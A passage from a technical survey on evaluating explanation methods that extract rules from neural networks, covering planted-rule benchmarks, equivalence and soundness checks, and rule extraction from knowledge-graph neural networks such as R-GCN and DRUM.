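### Checking the network before scoring explanations

To find out what the network learned, an evaluator can run it on inputs where the planted rules and their rivals give different answers. Call the planted rules P and a rival Q. The evaluator collects inputs with P(x) ≠ Q(x) and calculates

match with P = (number of these inputs where N(x) = P(x)) / (number of these inputs)

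With two classes, the network must agree with exactly one of P and Q on each of these inputs. A result near 100% means the network follows P rather than Q, and a result near zero means the opposite. Anything in between means it follows neither consistently.

In the ten-feature example, the obvious rival replaces x₁ with x₆, which has the same value as x₁ in 95% of rows. The two rule sets give different labels only when x₁ and x₆ differ, x₂ is on, and x₃, x₄ and x₅ are not all on. That happens in 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.875 = 2.2% of rows. A network that had learned the rival perfectly would therefore be 97.8% accurate on ordinary held-out data, and most evaluators would conclude that it had learned the planted rules. But the evaluator can test the network on all 224 of the 1,024 possible inputs where the two rule sets give different labels. A network that follows the planted rules gets all 224 right,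 and one that follows the rival gets none.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs is enough to detect some rivals. For example, if the network ignored x₂ and classified every input with x₁ as positive, it would be wrong on about 22% of them. The rivals worth testing are those that ordinary data can barely distinguish from the planted rules. They can be generated by swapping in correlated features or by replacing one class's rules with a default answer. Once extraction is complete, the extracted rules are also a useful rival, because the network's answers on inputs where these rules and P disagree show which of the two describes the network better.

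The check can only rule out the rival rules the evaluator thought of. Running every possible input, as González did, removes that limitation for the network's outputs. The evaluator must also repeat the check for every network, since another training run on the same data may produce a different rule.

Ross and colleagues ran a check of this kind on handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in one corner of each training image and made its shade depend on the digit, so a network could use either one to classify the image. They randomized the shade in the test images. The network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested without the squares. A network that used only the squares would have been right on about 10% of the test images. This network therefore used both the digit and the square, so a description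 that mentions only one is inadequate.

### Simpler checks in published tests

In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) checked what their model had learned before scoring any explanations. Their method explains a decision by listing influential training examples instead of rules, but testing it raises the same problem. They planted three rules, one at a time, in a collection of text messages labelled as spam or genuine, and deliberately gave about a fifth of the matching messages the opposite label. They then measured the model's accuracy on test messages that met each rule's condition.

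| Planted rule | Before | After | Model's accuracy on matching test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| French messages are spam | No French messages | 88 of 110 are spam | 83% |
| Messages under 30 characters with a question mark are spam | All 197 are genuine | 157 are spam | 85% |
| Messages with four digits in a row are genuine | 504 of 512 are spam | 398 are genuine | 92% |

Nematov and colleagues concluded that the model had learned all three rules. The evidence is strongest for the four-digit rule. Nearly all the messages it applies to had been spam, and they presumably still contained other signs of spam, such as offers of prizes. A model that relied on those signs would have answered "spam" where the planted rule gives "genuine", so these messages can distinguish such a model from one that learned the rule.

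The French rule has no such test. A model that reacts to accented letters, or to any unfamiliar words, would also label French messages as spam. Spanish messages would help tell these possibilities apart. The 83% is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers labelled the test messages. If a fifth of the messages had the opposite label, as in the training data, a model that always followed the rule would score about 80%. If all the labels followed the rule, the model broke it about one time in six.

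A weaker precaution is to explain only the cases that the network gets right. Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, generated data from equations and did this for two large travel datasets, on which their networks were between 82% and 97% accurate. This precaution removes cases where the network plainly departed from the equation, but it keeps cases where the network reached the right answer by the wrong rule. In the ten-feature example, a network that had learned the rival rule would get 97.8% of rows right, and the evaluator would compare explanations of all those rows with the wrong standard.

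Their third dataset is closer to González's design. It describes loan applications with three features of four values each, giving 64 combinations. The researchers removed ten as unrealistic and trained networks to classify the other 54 perfectly, so the equation is certain to predict the network's answers on those 54 but may not on the ten they removed. This matters for methods like LIME, which create new inputs by altering existing ones and may produce one of the ten.

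*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods Using Synthetic Ground Truth Datasets* (Moustafa, 2025) defines 12 types of rule, from a simple function of one feature to clusters in several dimensions. Moustafa combined these rules to generate 4,082 datasets, each with 10,000 rows and 48 features, and stored the rule and the features behind every label. He then trained a standard model, such as a random forest, on each dataset and chose 11 datasets ranging from the best to the worst model performance.

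Moustafa treats this range as a scale of complexity. The most complex datasets are apparently those on which the model did worst, so the planted rules are least likely to describe the model there. His main score compares the features in an explanation with the planted ones and gives more weight to complex datasets, so the least reliable comparisons count most. He has tried the benchmark on LIME and Anchors but has published only qualitative results. The stored rules would make it easy to add a check of what the model learned, for instance by changing only the planted features and seeing whether its answers change accordingly.

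### Four possible outcomes

Once the evaluator knows whether the network learned the planted rules, a comparison with the extracted rules can end in four ways.

| Did the network learn the planted rules? | Do the extracted rules match them? | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The extracted rules are right about the network's behaviour |
| Yes | No | The extracted rules are wrong about the network, unless they are the planted rules in another form |
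| No | Yes | The extracted rules are right about the data but wrong about the network |
| No | No | Nothing yet, because the extracted rules may describe what the network learned instead |

An evaluator who skips the check sees only the middle column and can rank two methods in the wrong order. In the fever example, the network responds only to the cough, but a surrogate tree can split on either symptom with equal success. If it splits on fever, it gets full marks for a false explanation, while a method that correctly finds the cough rule gets no marks.

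When neither the network nor the extracted rules match the planted ones, the evaluator has to compare the extracted rules with the network directly, on inputs where other candidate rules would give different outputs. The same applies when the network has only partly learned the planted rules. It makes sense to set the pass mark for "learned" before extracting any rules, and to report how many networks failed to reach it. Otherwise the results cover only networks that learned clean rules, and those networks are probably the easiest to explain.

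If a network learned the planted rules and a method returns them, that still doesn't prove the method got them from the network, since a decision tree trained on the labels might have found them too. A stronger test uses two networks that give the same answers on ordinary data but follow different rules, like the corner and top-row networks that Ross and colleagues trained on the same images. To describe both correctly, a method must return a different rule for each, which it can't do if it only recovers patterns in the data.

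## Scoring recovered rules against the known rules

To judge whether a method returned the planted rules, an evaluator has to decide when two rule sets count as the same. Some scores compare their form, which is how the rules look on the page. Others compare their meaning, which is the output they give for each input. Three features are enough to make the two kinds of score contradict each other:

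```
IF x1 AND x2      THEN positive
IF NOT x1 AND x3  THEN positive
OTHERWISE         negative
```

These planted rules classify four of the eight possible inputs as positive: 110, 111, 001 and 011, where the digits are x1, x2 and x3 in order. The table shows scores for five rule sets that a method might return. Rule precision is the share of extracted rules that exactly match a planted rule, and rule recall is the share of planted rules that appear among the extracted ones.

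| Extracted rules for "positive" | Rule precision | Rule recall | Same output | Extracted positives that are correct | Planted positives found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 and x2) or (not-x1 and x3) or (x2 and x3) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| (x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Each planted rule split in two by the remaining feature | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
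| x1 and x2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| x2 or x3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The extra rule in the first row lowers rule precision to 2/3 but doesn't change any outputs. When x2 and x3 are both on, the first planted rule applies if x1 is on, and the second applies if x1 is off. In the second row, a single flipped sign changes the output on three of the eight inputs.

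Two finer scores of form still rank the wrong rule set above the right one. The first is the share of recovered literals that come from the planted rules, where a literal is a feature or its negation. This share is 75% (three of four) for the wrong set, which has a flipped sign, and 67% (four of six) for the right set in the first row, which has an extra rule. The second is edit distance, the smallest number of literals to add, remove or change to match the planted rules, which is one for the flipped sign and two for the extra rule.

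The last two columns show whether each rule is sound and whether it is complete with respect to the planted rules rather than the network. The rule "x1 and x2" is sound because it implies the planted rules, and "x2 or x3" is complete because the planted rules imply it. Both agree with the planted rules on six inputs.

Exact matching is reasonable when a single rule defines the classifier, because two rules that each join yes-or-no conditions with AND give the same outputs only if they contain the same literals. This was the case in a test in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022), where the rule had two, four, six or eight components.

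When there are several planted rules, exact matching can penalize a fully correct answer. Suppose the planted rules are "x1" and "x2", either of which makes an input positive. A decision tree that tests x1 first has the positive paths "x1" and "not-x1 and x2". The tree classifies every input correctly, but only one of its two rules matches a planted rule. González noted that rules taken from tree paths contain redundant terms like "not-x1", and simplified them.

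### Testing for equivalence

When there are few features, the simplest test is enumeration, which means running both rule sets on every possible input. The rule sets are equivalent if their outputs never differ.

With a solver, the evaluator can compare the two rule sets without listing every input. The evaluator asks for an input that is positive under the extracted rules and negative under the planted ones, then for the reverse. If neither exists, the rule sets are equivalent. In the flipped-sign example, the solver could return 101 for the first query and 001 for the second. The same technique can check a rule against a network, but rule sets are usually much smaller than networks.

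A decision diagram is a decision tree that tests features in a fixed order, merges identical branches and skips tests that make no difference. For a given order, each function has exactly one diagram. The diagram for the planted rules tests x1, then x2 if x1 is on or x3 if x1 is off. The set with the extra rule produces the same diagram, but the set with the flipped sign produces a different one because it always outputs "negative" when x1 is off. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) lists equivalence, implication and counting as efficient operations on diagrams that share an order. Without a shared order, testing implication is co-NP-complete. A diagram can also be very large, depending on the function and the order.

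Reducing a rule set to its prime implicants produces a standard list of rules, which is the same for any two equivalent rule sets. A prime implicant is a minimal sufficient set of conditions, like the guaranteed explanations of single decisions described earlier. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) call the full list the Blake canonical form in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*. The planted rules have three prime implicants: "x1 and x2", "not-x1 and x3", and "x2 and x3". The list can grow exponentially, even for functions that a small decision tree can represent.

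An evaluator can check equivalence faster when both rule sets are decision trees. The evaluator pairs each path in one tree with each path in the other that ends in a different class, and looks for an input that satisfies both paths. If no pair has such an input, the trees are equivalent. Two trees with 50 leaves each have at most 2,500 pairs to check.

In practice, different trees often compute the same function. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) collected all the near-optimal small trees for several datasets. On data about who would accept a coupon, they found 666 trees on average but only 55 different functions. On data about reoffending, they found 12,785 trees but only 2,135 functions. A score that compares the form of trees would treat many of these duplicates as different explanations.

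### Which rules a person should read

The Blake canonical form of the planted rules includes "x2 and x3", the rule that looked redundant. The shortest description would omit it. But if x1 is a medical test that hasn't been run, and x2 and x3 are both on, it is the only one of the three rules that determines the answer. McTavish and colleagues use short rule sets for people to read and the Blake form to find every sufficient reason.

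The shortest rule set may not be unique either. Suppose the output is positive unless all three features have the same value. Three rules are enough to describe it: "x1 and not-x2", "x2 and not-x3", and "x3 and not-x1". Three different rules also work: "x2 and not-x1", "x3 and not-x2", and "x1 and not-x3". The two sets are equivalent but share no rules, so an evaluator who planted one and recovered the other would report a rule precision of zero.

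McTavish and colleagues tested whether trees were equivalent by reducing each one to a shortest rule set and comparing the results. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that the test works only if the program always chooses the same set when several are equally short, and that most programming languages don't guarantee this. An inconsistent choice could make equivalent trees look different, but it could not make different trees look equivalent.

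### Input combinations that never occur

Datasets often represent one attribute with several yes-or-no features. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) introduced NRI, a network that takes a table of examples and outputs rules for them. One of its rules for very good cars includes the conditions "safety is not low" and "safety is not medium". Since safety can only be low, medium or high, together these mean "safety is high".

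If the three safety features could take any values, the two versions would agree on only four of the eight combinations. But any real car has exactly one feature on, so only three combinations are possible, and the versions agree on all three. To test equivalence under such a constraint, the evaluator adds the constraint to the solver's query or skips the impossible inputs during enumeration.

The constraint must describe inputs that can't occur, not just inputs that are missing from the data. In the fever example, no patient in the dataset had only one symptom. Treating this as a constraint would wrongly make "IF fever" and "IF cough" equivalent.

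### Counting disagreements

Equivalence is a pass-or-fail test, but counting the inputs on which the recovered and known rules disagree shows how close a failed rule set came, much as Narodytska and colleagues' counts did for the precision of Anchors. *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* (2019) used the same technique to count how many inputs in the entire input space a decision tree classified correctly and incorrectly, compared with a known formula. *QuantifyML* (2021) extended this to other models, including neural networks.

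An evaluator can also weight each input by its probability. The rules with the flipped sign are wrong whenever x3 is on, unless x1 and x2 are both on too. If every feature is independent and on half the time, the rules are wrong on 37.5% of inputs. If x3 is on only 4% of the time, they are wrong on 0.04 × 0.75 = 3% of inputs. The weighted figure is the better estimate of how often the rules will mislead somebody, but it doesn't show that they are wrong in three quarters of the cases where x3 is on.

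Phua's results show how far equivalence and accuracy can diverge. He generated 2,000 random rule sets over 12 features at each level of complexity and counted how often NRI's output was logically equivalent to the original rules.

| Planted rules | Conditions in each | Equivalent rules recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 81.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 34.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 24.0% |

Accuracy stayed between 85% and 100% throughout, but it reveals little, as the third row shows. In that row, four rules with one condition each, on different features, make 15 of every 16 inputs positive. A rule set that misses one of the four is wrong on one input in 16, the same error rate as an empty explanation that always answers "positive".

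### Thresholds and wrong labels

Learned numeric thresholds almost never match the known ones exactly, so a score that requires rules to have identical form fails rules that are nearly right. Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken (2026), in *What Comes Next and Why*, give partial credit instead. Their rules predict the next event in a sequence from earlier events, such as a purchase between 1 and 11 days ago. When the events match, the score is the overlap of the two time intervals divided by their combined span. If the interval planted in the data is 1 to 11 days and the learned one is 3 to 13, the score is 8/12, or 0.67. How much the mismatch affects predictions depends on how many events fall on the days that only one of the intervals covers.

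Rule sets with thresholds can still be tested exactly for equivalence. The thresholds from both sets divide each feature into intervals, and neither set's output changes within a combination of intervals, so one test point per combination is enough. With three features and four thresholds on each, there are 5³ = 125 combinations. If the sets differ over "above" and "at least", the test also needs points exactly on the thresholds.

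Comparing rules by their form and comparing them by their outputs can each give a misleading score. In *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results* (2021), the planted rule accepts a workpiece if three measurements lie between limits that are themselves columns in the data. One method returned fixed numbers instead, such as "above 9.5". Its accuracy was 100%, but its precision and recall for the planted conditions were both zero. Precision and recall don't measure how close the fixed numbers were to the actual limits, and the accuracy score doesn't show that the extracted rule would fail to adjust if the factory changed the limits. Testing both rules on workpieces with new limits would reveal that failure.

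Wrong labels can sharply lower rule precision while barely affecting scores that compare outputs. Suppose a method recovers both rules in the earlier ten-feature example, but adds five rules that each reproduce the wrong label of one input. Rule precision falls from 100% to 29%, or two rules in seven, although the output changes on at most five of the 1,024 inputs.

Both kinds of score should use the planted rules as the standard even when the labels are noisy, because a tree that memorized every noisy label would score perfectly against those labels. In Phua's noise test, a decision tree's accuracy fell from 100% with clean labels to 69.9% with 30% flipped. A tree that had memorized the flipped labels would score about 70% against the clean ones. NRI's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 87.4%.

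### What published benchmarks report

Benchmarks use different kinds of score. Phua's main measure is equivalence, and González used accuracy on known formulas. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* reports how many of ten training runs reproduce a formula's truth table exactly, along with an average F1 score. On one formula, its best method reproduced the table in five runs, with an average F1 of 0.72. Another method returned "always false" in all ten runs, which still agrees with the formula on half of the yes-or-no inputs.

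Scores that compare the form of rules often match each rule with the most similar rule in the other set. *Seqret* (2025) calculates precision and recall this way, and limits how many rules can earn credit for precision so that repeating a rule doesn't raise the score. *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs* (2025) describes an approach that needs less computation, which turns rules into lists of word counts and compares those. If one list covers the whole rule set, it doesn't show which conditions belong together. For example, the planted rules and "(x1 and x3) or (not-x1 and x2)" contain the same four literals, so their lists are identical, but the two rule sets give the same output on only half of the inputs.

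Bauerschmidt and colleagues match rules in both directions. When they planted 20 rules, the learned rules mapped well onto the planted ones, but the reverse mapping was worse. They explain that their method missed some rules and shortened others. A learned rule with two of a planted rule's four conditions scores 1 when mapped onto the planted rule and 0.5 in reverse. The first score is too high, because the shortened rule can apply where the planted rule doesn't. That may have happened rarely here, since there were 128 types of event and two particular events would seldom occur at the right times by chance.

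In *RuDaS*, Cornelio and Thost (2019) scored the same results on both meaning and form. They planted rules that derive new facts from known ones, such as who is whose grandparent, and tested four rule learners on 120 datasets. Their H-score measures meaning by dividing the number of facts that both rule sets derive by the number that at least one derives. Their R-score measures form by comparing each planted rule with the closest learned rule.

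| Rule learner | Accuracy | H-score (meaning) | R-score (form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE+ | 84.9% | 0.232 | 0.335 |
| FOIL | 98.7% | 0.152 | 0.273 |
| Neural-LP | 98.5% | 0.103 | 0.191 |
| NTP | 92.2% | 0.073 | 0.181 |

Scoring rules by meaning instead of form ranks the four learners in the same order, so Cornelio and Thost consider the R-score a valid alternative that takes less computation. But all four did badly, and the two kinds of score are most likely to conflict when rules are nearly right, or right but in a different form. The R-score also can't fall when a learner adds false rules, because it measures only the closest match to each planted rule. Accuracy is misleading because most possible facts follow from neither the learned rules nor the planted ones, so the two sets agree on nearly everything. The learner with the best H-score has the lowest accuracy.

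### Which scores to report together

Meaning should come first, because a wrong output is a more serious fault than a redundant rule. A useful report would include:

- the share of trials in which the extracted rules were equivalent to the planted ones, and any constraints on the inputs;
- the share of extracted positives that were correct and the share of planted positives found, over all valid inputs or a stated sample;
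- agreement weighted by a stated distribution, beside the score for always giving the more common answer;
- the number of rules and conditions in the extracted and planted sets.

The two shares in the second item should stay separate, because a single score would hide whether the rules miss correct facts or derive false ones. In the RuDaS results, 60% of the facts that FOIL derived were correct, but it found only 23% of the planted facts. For AMIE+, only 30% of the derived facts were correct, but it found 73% of the planted facts.

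Checking individual rules against the prime implicants is fairer than exact matching, because it doesn't penalize a method for choosing a different but equally correct set of rules. Each extracted rule is either a prime implicant of the planted rules, true but longer than necessary, or false. All three rules in the first row of the opening table are prime implicants, and all four in the third row are true but too long. With the flipped sign, the check shows that "x1 and x2" is a prime implicant and "x1 and x3" is false.

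It also helps to include some datasets with no planted rules. Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained their model on ten datasets of random events, and it correctly returned no rules for any of them. A method that finds rules in random data will probably find false ones in other data too, and rule recall alone doesn't count false rules.

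## Testing rules extracted from knowledge-graph models

The rules so far classify one input at a time, such as a robot or a patient. Some networks instead take a collection of linked facts, and a prediction about one person can depend on facts about another. The collection can be any size, so an evaluator can't list every possible input. For some of these networks, though, a few runs are enough to prove a rule.

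A *knowledge graph* stores facts as labelled links between things. The fact contact(alice, bob) is a link from Alice to Bob. Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, and *link prediction* is the task of finding the missing links. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, give a small medical example:

```
hasSymptom(alice, fever)
indicativeOf(fever, flu)
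indicativeOf(fever, tuberculosis)
contact(alice, bob)
diagnose(bob, flu)
```

Suppose a model predicts one new fact from this graph, diagnose(alice, flu). A rule in Datalog, a logic language for deriving new facts from known ones, could explain the prediction. Here are two candidates:

```
Rule A: IF hasSymptom(x, z) AND indicativeOf(z, y)
        THEN diagnose(x, y)

Rule B: IF hasSymptom(x, z) AND indicativeOf(z, y)
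        AND contact(x, w) AND diagnose(w, y)
        THEN diagnose(x, y)
```

The letters are variables, and a rule applies wherever replacing them with people and things makes all its conditions match facts in the graph. Rule B derives only Alice's flu, while Rule A also derives tuberculosis, which the model did not predict.

### Proving a rule for every graph

Soundness and completeness mean the same here as for rules about single inputs, except that they cover every graph. Write M(D) for the facts that the model predicts from a graph D, and R(D) for the facts that the rules derive from it in one step:

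- R is sound if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every graph D.
- R is complete if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every graph D.

Alice's graph shows that rule A is unsound, but it can't show that rule B is sound, because the model might violate rule B on another graph.

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, describe a check that covers all graphs at once:

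1. Replace the rule's variables with made-up names, so that its conditions become a small graph. For rule A, this could be hasSymptom(a, c) and indicativeOf(c, b).
2. Run the model on that graph.
3. Look for the rule's conclusion, here diagnose(a, b), among the predictions. If it is missing, the small graph is a counterexample.
4. Repeat for every way in which variables could share a name, because the rule doesn't require x, y and z to be different.

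Three variables can share names in five ways: all are different, all are the same, or only two are the same, which can happen in three ways. So five runs are enough to check whether rule A is sound for infinitely many graphs.

The check works because any graph that meets the rule's conditions contains one of these small graphs under other names, and the model's predictions don't depend on names. The model must also be *monotonic*, meaning that adding facts never removes a prediction, so that the other facts in the larger graph can't cancel the prediction. If a model is not monotonic, a failed check still disproves the rule, but a passed check doesn't prove it.

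### Rules from Neural-LP and DRUM

Neural-LP and DRUM are neural models designed to learn rules. In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022) proved that rules extracted from Neural-LP can be both unsound and incomplete, so the rules may not match the model's predictions. They also noted that researchers often claimed without justification that extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" a model, and judged the rules by manual inspection, which can assess plausibility but not soundness.

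Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to DRUM, which Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) introduced in *DRUM*. Its rules are chains of links from x to y, each with a confidence score. To score a possible link, the model counts the matching chains of each kind, multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results:

score(x, y) = Σ weight(r) × (number of ways that rule r connects x to y)

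The model predicts the link if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5, the rule "IF contact(x, z) AND diagnose(z, y) THEN diagnose(x, y)" has a weight of 1, and all other rules have a weight of 0. A patient with one contact who has flu scores 1, so the model does not predict flu. With two such contacts, the score is 2 and the model predicts flu. An extraction method is unsound if it returns this rule, because the rule predicts flu after a single contact, and incomplete if it omits the rule, because the prediction after two contacts is then unexplained.

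The rule must state the conditions twice, with z₁ and z₂, and also require z₁ ≠ z₂, because otherwise both variables can refer to the same person. Plain Datalog has no such inequality condition. In general, a DRUM rule set is sound if it contains only rules whose confidence exceeds the model's prediction threshold, but for some models no plain Datalog program is both sound and complete.

Both groups found ways to fix the mismatch. Tena Cucala and colleagues modified Neural-LP so that its extracted rules are always sound and complete, and the modified model performed comparably on several benchmarks. Wang and colleagues added "is different from" conditions, which let the rules count matches. There can be any number of matches, but the rules only have to count until one kind of chain passes the threshold by itself, which takes two matches in the flu example. This gives a finite list of rules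 that is sound and complete for any DRUM model, although finding it can take too long in practice. Wang and colleagues therefore also proposed two restricted models, SMDRUM and MMDRUM, which can express less but are easier to extract rules from, and which performed competitively.

Sadeghian and colleagues had criticized Neural-LP for a different reason. If the data follow two three-step rules with no steps in common, a model of this type must also give high confidence to at least two rules that mix their steps. They call these mixed rules incorrect, and as descriptions of the data they are. However, the model uses them to score links, so an explanation that left them out would be simpler but less faithful to the model.

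The problem persists with more flexible rules. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) allows rules with branches and loops. During training, each condition is a weighted blend of all the available relations, so the model's predictions may not match those of any particular rule. A definite rule extracted from the model generally performs somewhat worse.

### Planting rules with LogInfer

LogInfer, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, plants rules in an existing knowledge graph. The experimenter chooses a pattern, fills in relations from the graph, and adds every fact that the resulting rules derive. Morris and colleagues used four patterns:

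| Pattern | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | IF R(x, y) THEN S(x, y) |
| Symmetry | IF R(x, y) THEN R(y, x) |
| Cup | IF R(x, y) AND S(y, z) AND T(w, x) THEN P(x, y) |
| Non-monotonic hierarchy | IF R(x, y) AND NOT S(y, z) THEN T(x, y) |

They set aside 10% of the facts in the enriched graph as prediction targets and used the rest as input. To make false examples, they replaced the relation in a true fact with a random one. The "superhier" versions contain many more facts that follow from hierarchy rules, to make those rules as easy as possible to learn.

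The original facts stay in the graph alongside the planted ones, so a network can learn genuine patterns that nobody planted. An extracted rule that wasn't planted therefore isn't necessarily a mistake. LogInfer is better suited to testing whether a model follows the planted rules than to counting false rules.

### High accuracy without a sound rule

The experiment used relational graph convolutional networks, or R-GCNs. Each layer updates a node's values by summing its neighbours' values, with different weights for each type of link. Morris and colleagues also trained a version that resets every negative weight to zero after each training step, which makes the network monotonic. The last row of the table is for a graph that mixes hierarchy rules with rules containing "NOT", and its soundness figures cover only the hierarchy rules.

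| Dataset | R-GCN: accuracy | R-GCN: planted rules sound | Non-negative version: accuracy | Non-negative version: planted rules sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 98.87% | 0% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WN-sym | 98.95% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| WN-superhier | 99.66% | 0% | 99.67% | 98% |
| FB-hier | 92.21% | 0% | 97.47% | 54.1% |
| FB-sym | 94.03% | 0% | 98.11% | 91.4% |
| FB-superhier | 98.87% | 0% | 99.67% | 51.9% |
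| WN-hier_nmhier | 89.0% | 0% | 66.9% | 52% |

On WN-superhier, the two versions differ by 0.01 points in accuracy and by 98 points in the share of planted rules that are sound. The zeros for the ordinary R-GCNs cover only planted rules, but Morris and colleagues proved that no Datalog rule at all was sound for these models.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to soundness among the non-negative networks. Their accuracy is 99.67% on both WN-superhier and FB-superhier, but 98% of the planted rules are sound on one and about half on the other. When a planted rule fails for these networks, it does so on the small graph used in the soundness check, which contains only the rule's conditions. Other facts in a larger graph may raise the score above the threshold, which would explain the high accuracy.

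The number of sound rules is also easy to misread. On WN-hier, the non-negative networks had an average of 31 sound rules with one condition and 3,095 with two. Adding a condition to a sound rule always gives another sound rule, so most of the two-condition rules are probably sound one-condition rules with an unnecessary condition added.

On WN-hier_nmhier, removing the negative weights lowered accuracy by 22 points. A monotonic network can't learn an exception, because a new fact can never cancel its prediction. The false examples in this dataset include cases where a planted exception applies, so a network that learns the rule without its "NOT" gets them wrong. Morris and colleagues also tried setting small weights to zero until a chosen share of the network's outputs was monotonic. With more than half of the outputs monotonic, accuracy was 69.6% and 30% of the planted hierarchy rules were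 sound. They describe this as a trade-off between performance and interpretability, but interpretability here means explanation by rules that can't contain "NOT". A richer rule language might explain the original network, which had 89% accuracy.

### Why extra neighbours break every rule

Suppose that meeting a rule's conditions gives a node a score of 3, that each neighbour of a certain kind lowers the score by 0.01, and that the network predicts the rule's conclusion if the score is at least 1. With 200 such neighbours, the score is exactly 1 and the network still predicts the conclusion, but adding one more lowers the score to 0.99 and the network no longer predicts it. The rule's conditions still hold, because adding a neighbour removes none of the original facts, so the rule derives something that the network doesn't predict.

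The same argument disproves every other rule with that conclusion. However high a score the rule's conditions produce, adding enough neighbours will bring it below the threshold. In a two-layer network, the new nodes can also affect the score from two links away, through an intermediate node. Morris and colleagues tried 1,000 random choices of node labels and link types on each network to find harmful combinations. A random search could miss a harmful combination, but one is enough for a proof, and they found one for every output of every ordinary R-GCN.

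The proof assumes that the network adds the values of each node's neighbours without dividing by the number of neighbours. The original R-GCN design allows either option, so the result doesn't apply to versions that take an average.

### Whether such graphs occur

The network may never be run on a graph like this in practice. The proof shows that some number of neighbours is enough, but that number could be in the millions, and the added nodes may need combinations of labels that never occur together in real data. On WN-superhier, where most of the true targets were consequences of planted rules, the R-GCN found 99.63% of the targets. The planted rules were therefore probably good predictors of the network's output on that graph, even though none of them was sound.

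The objection is reasonable if someone wants to know what the network does on graphs like the test graph, but weaker if they want a guarantee, because knowledge graphs grow and a well-known person or company can collect thousands of links. Someone who wants to suppress a prediction might also be able to add facts deliberately. Morris and colleagues say the result raises concerns about how well R-GCNs generalize, but a proof about all possible graphs can't replace a test of generalization, which would require graphs with more links than the training graph.

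Morris and colleagues list relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. A claim about realistic graphs would need a definition of "realistic", such as a maximum number of links of each type per node and a list of labels that can't occur together. The rule in the example above is sound for every graph in which each node has at most 200 of the harmful neighbours. The claim would also need a proof that covers every graph within those limits. A two-layer network only uses nodes up to two links away, so a limit on links leaves a finite number of neighbourhoods to check. There may still be far too many to run one by one, so a solver might have to search for the worst case.

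Without such a proof, an evaluator can report the smallest number of added neighbours found to break each rule, alongside the largest number of neighbours in the data. It also helps to measure how often the network predicts the facts that the rule derives on new graphs. Facts from the same graph are not independent because they share nodes, so 300 successes in one graph are weaker evidence than 300 spread over many graphs.

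### Networks that take averages

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies networks that average the values of each node's neighbours and have no negative weights. Suppose the rule "IF contact(x, z) AND Ill(z) THEN AtRisk(x)" is sound for such a network. If x's only contact is ill, the average is 1. Adding 999 healthy contacts lowers the average to 0.001, but the network must still predict that x is at risk. This must be true however many healthy contacts x has, so the illness can't make any difference. The network must therefore predict "at risk" for anyone who has a contact, ill or healthy.

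Morris and Horrocks prove that, for a broad class of rules without "NOT", any sound rule follows from simpler sound rules that mention only a node's own labels and whether it has links of certain types. For link prediction, their conditions can therefore only concern the same two things as the conclusion, in the same order. A symmetry rule reverses the order, so it can't be sound unless the network predicts the relation for every pair it considers.

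On WN-sym, the networks with non-negative weights that average the values of neighbouring nodes were 100% accurate, but they had a mean of only 0.4 sound rules each, none of which can have been a planted symmetry rule. The non-negative networks that add up those values were also 100% accurate, and all the planted rules were sound for them. A network can therefore be perfectly accurate on planted data without obeying any of the planted rules.

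Some rules that were proved sound for the network were plainly false of the data. On a dataset about universities, one such rule was that everything is a publication. Publications in that dataset have no incoming links, and the network learned to apply the label to every node. Proving the rule sound exposed this fault, which the network's 91.5% accuracy had not made obvious.

Morris and Horrocks also give a sound rule for each individual prediction. It describes the node's neighbourhood and limits the number of neighbours, for example to "exactly two contacts". Adding neighbours can't make the rule unsound, because the rule then no longer applies. These rules are long, averaging 25 conditions on the university data. But a simpler rule of the restricted kind was enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

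### Predicting links between unconnected things

Morris and colleagues' 2024 method can only predict a link between two things that already appear together in some fact. Most link-prediction systems don't have this limit, because they give each thing a list of numbers and use a *scoring function* to compare any two lists. In *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) extended the soundness check to these systems. The check works for scoring functions that only multiply and add non-negative numbers. Functions based on distance, such as TransE, subtract one list from another and can't be monotonic. In the experiments, making the whole system monotonic either reduced performance slightly or improved it, and the researchers could extract many sound rules.

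The choice of scoring function can force a system to follow false rules. DistMult, a popular one, gives a link the same score in both directions. If "IF A THEN parent(x, y)" is sound for a system that uses DistMult, "IF A THEN parent(y, x)" must be sound too, so whenever A holds, the system predicts that x and y are each other's parents.

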